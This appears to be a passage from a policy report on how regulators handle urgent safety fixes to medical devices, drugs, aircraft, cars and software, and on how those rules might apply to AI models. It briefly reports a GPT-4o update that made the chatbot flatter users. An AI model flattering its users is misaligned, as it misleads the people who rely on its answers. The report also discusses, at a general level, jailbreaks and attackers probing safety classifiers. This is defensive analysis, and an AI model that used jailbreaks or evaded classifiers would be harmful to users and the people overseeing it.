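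It's unclear how much of the year was review, because the dates don't include the day Abbott filed the firmware. If the company used the 180-day route and the FDA met its target, the agency had the file for no more than half the year. With a real-time supplement, the FDA would have had it for about a quarter of the year. The rest of the time went to arguing over whether the flaws were real, building and testing the repair, and responding to the FDA. A file-and-go route could have removed only the time Abbott spent waiting for the agency.

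### Plans approved in advance

Software that learns from data creates a problem for case-by-case review because its makers expect to retrain it. Congress responded in the same December 2022 law with section 515C, which lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its device application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without a new 510(k) or supplement. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision.

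The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The agency published a draft in April 2023 and the first final version 20 months later. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts, which describe the changes, set out how the company will develop, test and release them, and assess their impact. The second part, the modification protocol, matters most because it replaces the reviewer's later judgement with tests that the company and the FDA have already agreed on.

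Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The cleared version catches 94% of collapsed lungs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of images without one (its specificity). The company expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan describes retraining the software on images from additional scanner models. These numbers are invented, but a real plan would need similar ones.

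The protocol requires a test on 1,000 images that the engineers have not used for training, including 300 that show a collapsed lung. The retrained version must reach 90% sensitivity and 88% specificity overall, and it must meet a separate minimum for each type of scanner. The separate minimums are there to catch the main danger identified in the impact assessment, that the software could improve on the new scanners but get worse on the old ones.

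A year later, hospitals report that the software misses collapsed lungs on a new portable scanner. The company retrains it, and the new version has 93% sensitivity and 89% specificity, with no scanner type below its minimum. The company documents the results, tells users about the change and releases it the same week. If specificity had fallen to 86%, the company would have had to try again or file a new 510(k). It couldn't use the plan to add detection of broken ribs, whatever the scores, because the plan doesn't describe that change.

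The size of the test matters as well. For a measured sensitivity p on n images that show the condition, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 300) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

The true sensitivity is therefore probably between 90.1% and 95.9%, with the low end just above the 90% minimum. If the software had scored 92%, it would still have passed, but its true sensitivity could plausibly have been below the minimum. The company needs more images to measure smaller differences, and it has to collect them before the emergency.

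A plan saves time later by requiring more work at the start. The company must predict what it will want to change and persuade the FDA that its tests would catch a bad version. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some modifications still require a new submission even when a company has a plan. Emergo by UL reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025. That total is poor evidence of how well the plans work, because it includes devices without plans, and companies with plans may not have used them to repair anything.

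### Who may strengthen a drug warning

Drug rules also let some companies change a label without waiting for FDA approval, and two Supreme Court cases show what happens when other companies can't. Under 21 CFR 314.70(c), the maker of a brand-name drug can add or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives its supplement. The company needs newly acquired information and reasonable evidence that the drug may cause the problem. If the FDA later rejects the change, it can order the company to stop selling the drug with the new label.

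The first case, *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), concerned Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug. Diana Levine lost part of an arm to gangrene after a clinician injected the drug by a risky method. She sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, over the inadequate warning. Wyeth argued that it couldn't satisfy state law because the FDA had approved the label. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without prior approval.

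Makers of generic drugs have less freedom to change their labels, because federal law requires those labels to match the brand's. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients who had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, sued the makers under state law for failing to strengthen the warning. The FDA told the Supreme Court that a generic maker could use the fast route only to copy a change to the brand's label or to follow the agency's instructions. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the patients couldn't bring these claims because the makers could not lawfully have strengthened the warning on their own.

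A patient's right to sue could therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug or the generic. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers use the fast route, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018. Critics had objected that identical drugs could carry different warnings.

The decisions settle who could act and who could be liable, and they show that a fast route affects a company's incentives as well as its speed. A company that is free to fix a problem has trouble blaming the regulator when it doesn't. But a company worried about lawsuits may add weak warnings that distract doctors from the important ones, and the requirement for new evidence is partly meant to prevent this. The decisions don't measure how many injuries faster warnings prevent, and a warning helps only if doctors read it and change what they prescribe.

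Generic drug makers are in a similar position to a business that builds a product on somebody else's AI model. The business may see a harmful behaviour first but be unable to retrain the model. Unlike a generic drug maker, it can often add its own filter or withdraw the feature.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

A cleared device has a defined purpose and a specification, so a company can say fairly precisely what counts as restoring it. A general-purpose chatbot has millions of uses, and no regulator has approved a full description of how it should answer. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it had kept the old version. Proving that a newly trained model had returned to an acceptable level of flattery would have been much harder, because there was no agreed measure of what was acceptable.

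The difference is smaller for a safety classifier. Like the X-ray software, it sorts inputs into categories, and its developer can measure both missed attacks and false alarms, so it is a better candidate than the main model for a plan approved in advance. But attackers study a new classifier to find what it misses, whereas X-rays don't change in response to the software. A fixed set of test questions therefore goes out of date faster than a set of X-rays, and publishing it would help the attackers.

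An official can read a new warning on a drug or device label and see that it makes the label more cautious, but most AI fixes can't be checked this way. A stricter classifier may look just as cautious and still stop a security team from repairing its own software. A regulator therefore can't tell whether a change will make people safer just from seeing that it is stricter.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. A bad pacemaker update can leave a patient without a working device, and the manufacturer can't recall every patient to a clinic overnight. An AI developer can usually roll back a bad classifier for all its users within a day, but it can also send a bad one to all of them at once, so the damage may spread before anyone notices. The FDA's strictest routes make most sense for changes that are hard to undo. Among AI models, that describes a release of open weights far better than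 an update to a hosted chatbot.

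## What aircraft and car software rules show

An aviation regulator can order airlines to deal with a dangerous fault within hours, but new flight-control software usually needs approval before anyone can install it. Under these rules, Boeing's 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, while airlines repaired nearly all of about 6,000 Airbus A320-family aircraft within days in November 2025. The Airbus repairs were faster mainly because Airbus could return to an earlier, certified version of its software, whereas Boeing had to write a new one.

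### How a change to aircraft software gets approved

Every airliner model has a type certificate, which records the regulator's finding that the design meets its safety rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificate, which covers the software in the flight-control computers. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* classify a design change as minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly, and as major otherwise.

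The manufacturer decides whether a change is minor or major, much as a device maker decides whether it needs a new 510(k). According to the FAA, some companies may approve their own minor changes before sending the agency any data. For a major change, the company must submit its evidence, show that the change and everything it affects meet the rules, and certify compliance. An application to change an airliner stays valid for five years, so the rules allow for slow projects.

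Urgent repairs go through the same process, even when the regulator has demanded them. If the FAA decides that only a design change will correct an unsafe condition, the manufacturer must submit one for approval and can send airlines the details only after it is approved.

The amount of evidence required depends on what could happen if the software failed. Aircraft makers usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA accepts. It has five levels, each with a number of objectives the developer must meet, such as testing every requirement.

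| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* describes the aim as matching the evidence to the potential effect of a failure. An AI law could use similar levels, but the worst failure of a general-purpose chatbot would be much harder to rate than that of a computer that moves one part of a wing.

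Before changing approved software, engineers do a change impact analysis, tracing which requirements, code and tests the change touches and which other systems rely on them. They then repeat the tests that the change could have affected. FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) gives advice on this analysis. A company can also save work by reusing development processes that the FAA accepted on an earlier project. Among other conditions, FAA's *AC 20-115D* requires an analysis showing no significant changes to those processes.

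This kind of tracing works poorly on a language model because nobody can say which behaviours each weight controls. It works better on a safety classifier. Engineers know which requests pass through the classifier and what happens when it blocks one, so they can limit most of their retesting to those paths.

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check everything itself, so under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, it lets selected employees of a manufacturer check and approve designs on its behalf. This shortens the wait for approval, but those employees are judging their own company's work. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight of the 737 MAX.

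### Emergency airworthiness directives

An airworthiness directive is a binding order to all operators of a particular type of aircraft. The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and takes public comments before making it final. In an emergency, the FAA skips those steps and sends the directive straight to operators, who must comply by its deadline, sometimes before the next flight.

A directive can require an inspection, a new part, an operating limit or a different procedure for pilots, so the FAA can impose an interim measure while the manufacturer works on the permanent repair. If no interim measure seems good enough, the FAA can ground the aircraft with an emergency order of prohibition. It used both powers on the 737 MAX.

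### How the MAX's faulty software passed review

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, they made the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

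The FAA certified this design in March 2017. Insurance Journal (2020) summarised an inspector general's timeline of the certification. At a technical meeting in 2012, Boeing showed the FAA 482 slides, with two lines of text that mentioned MCAS. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser more than four times as far, but didn't point this out to the FAA's certification engineers. The company assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within four seconds, so the system received a less critical safety rating and avoided a more complex assessment. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing.

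The software that caused the crashes had been through years of mandatory review. The review failed partly because the riskiest change came late and its developer treated it as unimportant. An AI regulator that relies on developers to rate their own changes could make the same mistake.

### From the first crash to the grounding

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators shared early data from the flight recorder with the FAA on November 4. The agency assessed the risk the next day and issued a binding emergency directive on November 7, three days after receiving the data, according to the FAA (2020).

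The directive told pilots to follow a revised version of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if they saw certain warning signs. It did not mention MCAS, which most MAX pilots had never heard of. The agency had deleted the name from its draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse crews, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that an MCAS failure looked significantly different from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so crews would be slower to diagnose it.

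On November 27 a Boeing official told the pilots' union at American Airlines that the software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish", or until about early January.

On December 3 the FAA estimated the risk of flying the MAX with the new pilot procedure but without new software. It predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over 30 years if the fleet had 4,800 aircraft and one pilot in 100 failed to respond correctly. It also expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. The public learned of the estimate only when the House committee released it a year later, FlightGlobal reported. The FAA played down the estimate's importance and said it had used the analysis to validate its decision to issue the directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

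Fifteen crashes sounds like an obvious reason to ground the aircraft, but the estimate covered 30 years and a much larger fleet. Spread evenly, it works out at one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft (4,800 × 30 / 15). By March 2019 there were 387 MAX aircraft in the world. The chance that one of them would crash in the seven months before July was therefore roughly

387 × (7/12) / 9,600 ≈ 0.024, or about one in 40.

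That rough calculation suggests why officials might have thought they could wait, but the result depends heavily on how pilots respond. If one in ten had failed to respond correctly, the chance would have been about one in four. There was already evidence that the FAA's assumption was too optimistic. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing couldn't find any record of telling the FAA. The inspector general later found that the agency lacked measured data on how pilots react in abnormal situations, according to HSToday.

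The first crash should also have raised doubts. About 240 MAX aircraft were in service by then, and the oldest had carried passengers for only 17 months, so the fleet had flown at most 340 aircraft-years. Either the Lion Air crash was extraordinarily bad luck, or the FAA was counting on one revised procedure to make the aircraft nearly 30 times safer.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. China, Britain and other countries grounded the MAX within two days, while the FAA said it had no basis to ground it. The FAA grounded it on March 13, after Boeing showed officials how closely the flight's movements matched those of the first MAX that crashed. By then, airlines had been flying the MAX without a software fix for 135 days after the first crash.

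### Twenty months on the ground

FAA (2021) collects the agency's public statements from the grounding onwards, and FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) gives dates for the main tests. Together they show roughly how the time was divided.

| Period | Days | Was the MAX in service? | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 to March 13, 2019 | 135 | Yes | Boeing redesigned MCAS |
| March 13 to June 26, 2019 | 105 | No | Boeing continued the redesign and had not made its final submission by May 22 |
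| June 26, 2019 to October 16, 2020 | 478 | No | Boeing repaired further faults, while regulators tested and audited the new software |
| October 16 to November 18, 2020 | 33 | No | The FAA checked Boeing's final documents, approved the design and lifted the grounding |

Boeing aimed to finish the redesign by April 12, 2019. On April 1 the FAA said Boeing needed more time to make sure it had found and addressed every relevant problem. On June 26 the FAA reported a new potential risk that Boeing had to address.

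The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors and stops working if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that pilots lose control using the column alone. These changes addressed how MCAS behaved in both crashes.

Most of the later work concerned other faults. Boeing and the FAA found a very unlikely failure in a flight-control computer that would have required a quick response from the pilots. Boeing rewrote the software so that the aircraft's two computers check each other. It also found that some wiring didn't meet the rules on separation, so every aircraft needed physical work as well as new code. In January 2020 the new software stopped both computers from starting properly on a test aircraft, although it had worked in simulators. That April Boeing announced two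 more software problems, one of which could have caused a runaway stabiliser independently of MCAS.

This time the FAA made all the compliance decisions itself. More than 40 of its staff worked on the review full time, and the agency spent over 60,000 hours on it. Boeing still did most of the testing. FAA staff did about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's tests.

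Some steps added little time because they overlapped. The FAA took public comments on the new directive for 45 days, until September 21, 2020. During that time, it finished testing how the software handled failures and completed its last software audit, while regulators from four jurisdictions evaluated pilot training. If the FAA had asked for comments only after this work was done, the grounding would probably have lasted at least six weeks longer.

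### Whether review caused the delay

Boeing had not finished its fix before the second crash, Flight 302, so it would have had nothing to release even if the rules had let it file a fix and release it without waiting for approval. The company had missed its own six-week forecast, and its next target date was a month after the crash.

Dealing with the regulator may still have slowed the work. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2019 that Boeing and the FAA had disagreed about how extensive the fix should be, and that US officials blamed a federal government shutdown for another five weeks of delay. The exchange of letters about pilot training was also slow. On December 13, 2018, the FAA asked Boeing to propose training for the redesigned system. Boeing took 48 days to answer, and the FAA took another 30 to accept the proposal for evaluation. The two sides had scheduled the simulator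 tests for March 13, the day of the grounding.

The disagreement over the scope of Boeing's fix resembles the argument over Fable 5, where Anthropic and the government also had to settle what a repair had to achieve. Such arguments can take weeks, but an agency's statistics on review times don't include them because they come before the formal submission. The Boeing case doesn't show, however, that the company would have had safe software in use by March 10 if it could have released it without approval.

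A better argument is that Boeing could have started with a shorter list of repairs. If it had been able to release just the sensor comparison and the limit on repeated activation in January, those two changes might have prevented the second crash. Fixes for the wiring and the rare computer fault could have waited, since neither problem caused either accident. It is uncertain whether Boeing could have had a reliable version of the first two changes that early, and its later software problems are a reason for doubt.

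Review clearly kept the MAX out of service for longer after the grounding. The regulator accounted for most of the final 33 days and must have accounted for some of the 478 days before that, though Boeing was also building and correcting software throughout. The delay cost airlines and Boeing a lot of money, but it did not expose passengers to the faulty MCAS, because the grounded aircraft carried no passengers. The wait for a fix was deadly in the 132 days between the crashes, when the MAX kept flying and the only protection was a procedure for pilots.

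For AI rules, the choice of interim measure therefore matters at least as much as the length of the review. The FAA's interim measure left the fault in place and depended on people reacting correctly under pressure.

### The A320 rollback of November 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched downwards without any command from the pilots. They diverted to Tampa, where several people went to hospital. Airbus's investigation found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the moving surfaces that make an aircraft pitch and roll. The problem affected aircraft with a recent version of that computer's software.

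On November 28, Airbus alerted airlines and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive. Airlines had to fix each affected aircraft before it carried passengers again. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320-family fleet.

Most of them needed only the previous version of the software reloaded, which took two or three hours per aircraft. Some older aircraft needed new hardware, which took longer. Airlines cancelled or delayed flights over the busy weekend at the end of the US Thanksgiving holiday, but by December 1 Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

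Regulators had already certified the earlier software, so nobody had to prove its safety from scratch. They only had to agree that it lacked the new weakness and that going back to it was better than continuing to fly with the newer version. The directive could therefore order the repair immediately, rather than a temporary measure while a new design went through approval.

Only the last stage, the repair, was fast. Airbus and the regulators took 29 days to go from the JetBlue flight to the directive, and the affected aircraft kept flying meanwhile. Finding the cause took nearly ten times as long as most of the repairs. As with GPT-4o's flattery, the rollback could begin only after someone realized the newer version was the problem.

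### Software updates for cars

Carmakers can send new software to vehicles over the internet, which puts them in a position closer to an AI developer's. United Nations Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs these updates in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. It requires each carmaker to have a software update management system, which consists of procedures for tracking versions, testing updates and recording which vehicles received each one. An approval authority assesses the procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

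For each update, the carmaker decides whether the change affects anything covered by the vehicle's approvals, such as its brakes or steering. If it doesn't, the company records its reasoning and releases the update. If it does, the company has to go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or ask for more tests. Software that matters to an approval can carry an identification number, which the carmaker changes when an update affects that approval. Inspectors can easily check this number to see whether a car is running the approved version.

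The regulation has no separate fast route for urgent defects. A carmaker could fix a fault in the entertainment system immediately but might need an extended approval to fix one in the brakes. The repairs most likely to save lives can therefore face the heavier procedure, as sometimes happens under the FDA's device rules. The carmaker can shorten the wait by preparing its evidence in advance, and can reduce the risk in the meantime by telling owners not to use the faulty feature, or not to drive, until the update arrives.

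China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened the country's rules in a joint notice in February 2025. Carmakers must file over-the-air updates with the ministry before releasing them. If an update changes the main technical specifications in the vehicle's approval, the carmaker must first get permission for the change. Updates to more advanced automated driving, where the car is in control for part of the journey, also need the ministry's approval.

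In China, an update that removes a safety defect counts as a recall. The carmaker must file a recall plan with the market regulator, and the notice forbids companies from using updates to hide defects. Filing a plan is less burdensome than waiting for approval, but a repair to an automated driving function could require both. The rule against hidden repairs is clearly useful, because a quiet fix leaves owners unaware that they were in danger and prevents the regulator from checking whether the fix worked.

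No one seems to have published measurements of how long urgent repairs wait under either the UN regulation or the Chinese notice. The data would be easy to collect. A regulator would need the dates on which the carmaker had a tested fix, the carmaker filed or applied, any approval was granted, and most cars had installed the update. Without the first date, no one could tell from the records whether slow engineering by the carmaker or slow review by the regulator caused a delay.

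### When going back to an approved version works

Boeing could not have repaired the MAX by returning to earlier software, as Airbus did, because every version since the aircraft entered service had included MCAS. Switching MCAS off would not have been enough either, since without it the aircraft did not meet the FAA's rules on how the controls must feel. A rollback works only if an earlier approved version lacks the fault and meets the rules by itself.

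Going back to an old version also works only if that version still runs. Airlines could reload the old A320 software quickly because Airbus could supply it and most of the installed computers accepted it. UN Regulation 156 requires something similar on a smaller scale. If an update fails or stops partway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or go into a safe state. This requirement doesn't protect drivers from an update that installs correctly but makes the car behave dangerously.

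An AI developer can meet these conditions more easily than an aircraft maker. It can store the last approved model with its system prompt and classifiers, and periodically check that the whole set still works. Keeping them together matters because the developer may never have tested an old model with a new classifier, or a new model with an old one.

An old AI system's approval goes out of date faster, though, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. A developer should therefore test its stored version against new attacks as they are reported. Otherwise, it may discover during an emergency that the version it has permission to restore has the same flaw as the one it wants to replace.

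## Weighing a late fix against a faulty one

Reviewing safety fixes before release is worthwhile if the faulty fixes it catches would have done more harm than the delay. Software security has decades of data on both faulty fixes and delays. About 6% to 24% of software fixes are faulty, depending on how researchers count, and when attackers do exploit a newly published flaw, they usually start within a week. AI developers have published very little comparable data, so anyone judging a review rule has to rely on estimates. A short formula shows which estimates matter most.

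### The break-even condition

The expected benefit of reviewing a safety fix that is ready for release is p × c × L, where p is the chance that the fix is faulty, c is the share of faulty fixes that a review would catch, and L is the loss from releasing a faulty fix instead of catching it.

On the other side, let h be the harm the flaw does each day if nobody limits it, m the share of that harm an interim measure removes, and d the number of days review adds. Each day of waiting then costs h × (1 − m). Review pays when

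p × c × L > h × (1 − m) × d.

Dividing both sides by the daily harm gives the longest delay worth accepting:

break-even delay = (p × c × L) / (h × (1 − m)).

Suppose that one fix in ten is faulty (p = 0.1), review catches half of the faulty ones (c = 0.5), and a faulty fix does 400 units of harm (L = 400). Review therefore prevents an average of 20 units of harm per fix. The original flaw does 10 units of harm a day (h = 10), but an interim measure removes 80% of it (m = 0.8), which leaves 2 units a day. At that rate, review breaks even at a delay of 10 days, so it is worthwhile if it takes one week but not if it takes two. These numbers are invented, and the units can be dollars or injuries as long as L and h use the same ones.

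L is easy to overstate. It should count only the extra loss from releasing the faulty version first, because even when a reviewer catches the fault, people have to wait for the developer to build another fix. If the developer wrongly believes a fix works and removes the interim measure, the daily harm rises from 2 units back to 10. That adds 8 units of harm a day, or 400 if nobody notices for 50 days.

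Reviewers can also reject good fixes. If they reject 5% of them, and each rejection adds ten days, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 × 2 = 0.9 units. That shortens the break-even delay only to about nine and a half days.

### Interim measures and staged release

Each row of this table changes the example in one respect, except the last, which changes two.

| Change to the example | Break-even delay |
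|---|---|
| None | 10 days |
| Interim measure removes 95% of the harm | 40 days |
| Interim measure removes half of the harm | 4 days |
| No interim measure | 2 days |
| Review catches 90% of faulty fixes | 18 days |
| Only one fix in 50 is faulty | 2 days |
| Staged release cuts the loss from a faulty fix to 40 | 1 day |
| Staged release and no interim measure | About 5 hours |

A long review is easier to justify when a good interim measure limits harm during the wait. Staged release weakens the case for a long review, because it limits the damage from a faulty fix and so leaves less for the review to prevent.

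A staged release can also protect users with much less harm from delay than a review. Suppose a developer gives the fix to 5% of users for one day, and that this is enough to expose a fault and hold the loss to 40 units. This saves an expected 0.1 × 360 = 36 units, while the delay adds at most 2 units, the harm the flaw does in a day. In the same example, a ten-day review saves 20 units and adds 20 through delay.

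Staging works only for faults that show up quickly. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery, even with the update in general use. Staging also protects less against a jailbreak than against an ordinary fault, since an attacker with several accounts can keep using one that doesn't have the fix yet.

The two kinds of harm often fall on different people, so before using the formula, a regulator has to decide how many refused coding questions are as bad as one successful break-in. Reasonable people will disagree about that number, and it can easily change the result.

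### How often fixes are faulty

The best evidence on p comes from ordinary software. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined post-release fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, the figure was 39%. People who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes, which is a reason to worry about hurried repairs by whoever is available.

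Security patches seem to do somewhat better. In open-source projects between 2005 and 2016, an estimated 7% of security fixes left the hole at least partly open, and about 5% introduced new errors. These estimates rest on a hand check of only 50 vulnerabilities that had needed more than one change. Developers typically took half a year to finish an incomplete fix and about a month to correct one that had broken something.

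Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, used software to check 8,100 security patches and found that 476 of them (5.9%) had needed a later patch to complete them. In 84.6% of those cases, the public vulnerability reports didn't mention the later patch, so anyone relying on the reports would have thought the first one was enough. One example closely resembles a failed jailbreak filter. In 2018 the makers of Electron, a tool for building desktop applications, tried to block malicious links with a list of forbidden terms, but the list mishandled upper and lower case, so attackers could still get through.

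A p of 0.1 is therefore reasonable for ordinary software. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, a p of 5.9% gives a break-even delay of about 6 days, and 24.4% gives about 24 days. But the studies count minor faults along with serious ones. If most are minor, the average L is small and the acceptable delay is shorter.

Fixes written by AI could have a much higher error rate before testing. The password-manager company 1Password had language models write patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities that needed complex repairs. Its paper, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, reports that only 26.0% of the patches solved the problem without materially changing the application's behaviour or creating new security problems. This is not a typical rate, because the researchers chose hard cases and gave the models some inaccurate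 information. It also describes patches before a developer has tested them, whereas p should be the chance that a fault remains after the developer's own tests, which leave fewer faults for an outside reviewer to find if they are done well.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. Before July 2024, the company released new versions in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It also sent out small files describing newly observed attack methods. These went to all customers at once to protect them quickly.

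At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files. A new rule in it checked 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory outside the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so neither testing nor more than four months of use had exposed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the new file because it was also written as if the program supplied 21.

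CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many couldn't start properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses.

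Sending the file to 1% of the affected computers first would have crashed about 85,000 of them. If losses had fallen in proportion, they would have been about $54 million. The crashes began almost immediately, so an hour's trial would probably have been enough. The other customers would have received protection against some new attack methods an hour later, but that delay is very unlikely to have cost nearly as much as the trial would have saved.

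A government reviewer who only read the automatic checker's results would have approved the file, but one who loaded it onto a few Windows computers running Falcon would probably have seen a crash within minutes. The value of c can therefore be close to zero or close to one for the same fault, and a longer review doesn't necessarily raise it. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

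A hosted AI model is easier to restore, which usually makes L smaller. But if a faulty fix caused an AI agent to delete its users' files, a rollback wouldn't bring the files back.

### How long to wait before installing a patch

System administrators have faced a similar choice for decades. An administrator who installs a patch at once may break a working system, and one who waits may be hacked. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, proposed installing the patch at the first time t when

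p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach.

Here e_patch is the cost of installing the patch, p_fail(t) is the chance that the patch turns out to be bad, and e_recover is the cost of recovering if it does. On the right, p_breach(t) is the chance of a break-in without the patch, and e_breach is the cost of recovering from one. As time passes, other people try the patch and report problems, so p_fail falls for a patch that still looks sound. Meanwhile, attackers learn about the flaw, so p_breach rises.

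To estimate p_fail, Beattie and his co-workers examined 136 published vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001. Developers had released patches for 112 of these, and later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches, or about 18%. At least three of the replacements were also faulty. Half of the faulty patches took more than 17.5 days to attract a public warning, and one took 500. Based on the shape of the data, they suggested waiting either 10 or 30 days before installing patches.

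Those waiting times are now out of date because attackers have become much faster, and the reasoning behind them applies only partly to pre-release review. An administrator who waits ten days learns from everybody who installed the patch on the first day. The paper includes a joking footnote that its advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it. When a regulator holds a fix back from all users, new information can come only from testing. Time in a queue increases d but not c. In the earlier queue example, safety fixes waited about a day and a half with priority and almost five weeks without it, so priority alone can determine which side of a ten-day break-even point the same review falls on.

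If half the faults in bad patches took more than two weeks to surface in general use, a reviewer with a few days needs to look for them actively and will still miss some.

### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Rapid7, a security company, tracked 43 serious vulnerabilities that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026. Attackers took an average of three days after public disclosure to exploit them, and 71% of the exploitation came within the first week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 without a login or any action by the victim.

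Google's figures count from the release of the patch instead. Attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average was −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began before the patch was released, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes as routine. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers first tried to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw four days before the patches came out, and that mass attacks began shortly after the release. If attacks are already under way when a fix is ready, the loss from each day of review is the full h × (1 − m).

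These averages cover only exploited flaws. Google's researchers counted 141 of those from January to August 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. But more than 67,000 new vulnerabilities had entered the public catalogue by late September. Attackers were therefore known to have exploited only about one in 500, and for most of the rest h was probably close to zero. A regulator that assumed every reported flaw would be under attack within three days would greatly overstate the harm from waiting. When attacks do occur, they can multiply quickly. One group exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups had joined by the seventh day.

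Researchers disagree about how much AI has contributed to this. Google's team thinks attackers may be using AI to work out what changed between unpatched and patched software. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and its head of intelligence said that an explosion in AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized".

The review process can help attackers if details leak. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, from only a rough idea of what it was about. A public notice that a company has asked to change its defences against a certain kind of attack could give attackers enough of a hint to do the same. Filings about urgent fixes should stay confidential until the fix is out.

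Ordinary software also has a long delay after release that a hosted AI model largely avoids. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a Moody's report described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). A week of review would lengthen that wait by about 8%. An AI developer can update a hosted model for everyone within hours, so a week of review could make up most of the time that people remain exposed.

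Using a public jailbreak takes no exploit code, so the harm may begin sooner than Rapid7's three days. If attacks begin only after a delay, the formula should count only the days with attacks. Suppose a jailbreak becomes public on day 0, the fix is ready on day 1 and attacks begin on day 3. A two-day review then adds no harm. A 14-day review allows 12 days of attacks. At 2 units a day, that is 24 units of harm, more than the 20 units of benefit in the example.

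### Side effects of safety fixes to AI models

Software engineers can often limit a patch to a few lines of code, but the side effects of retraining a model or a filter are harder to contain.

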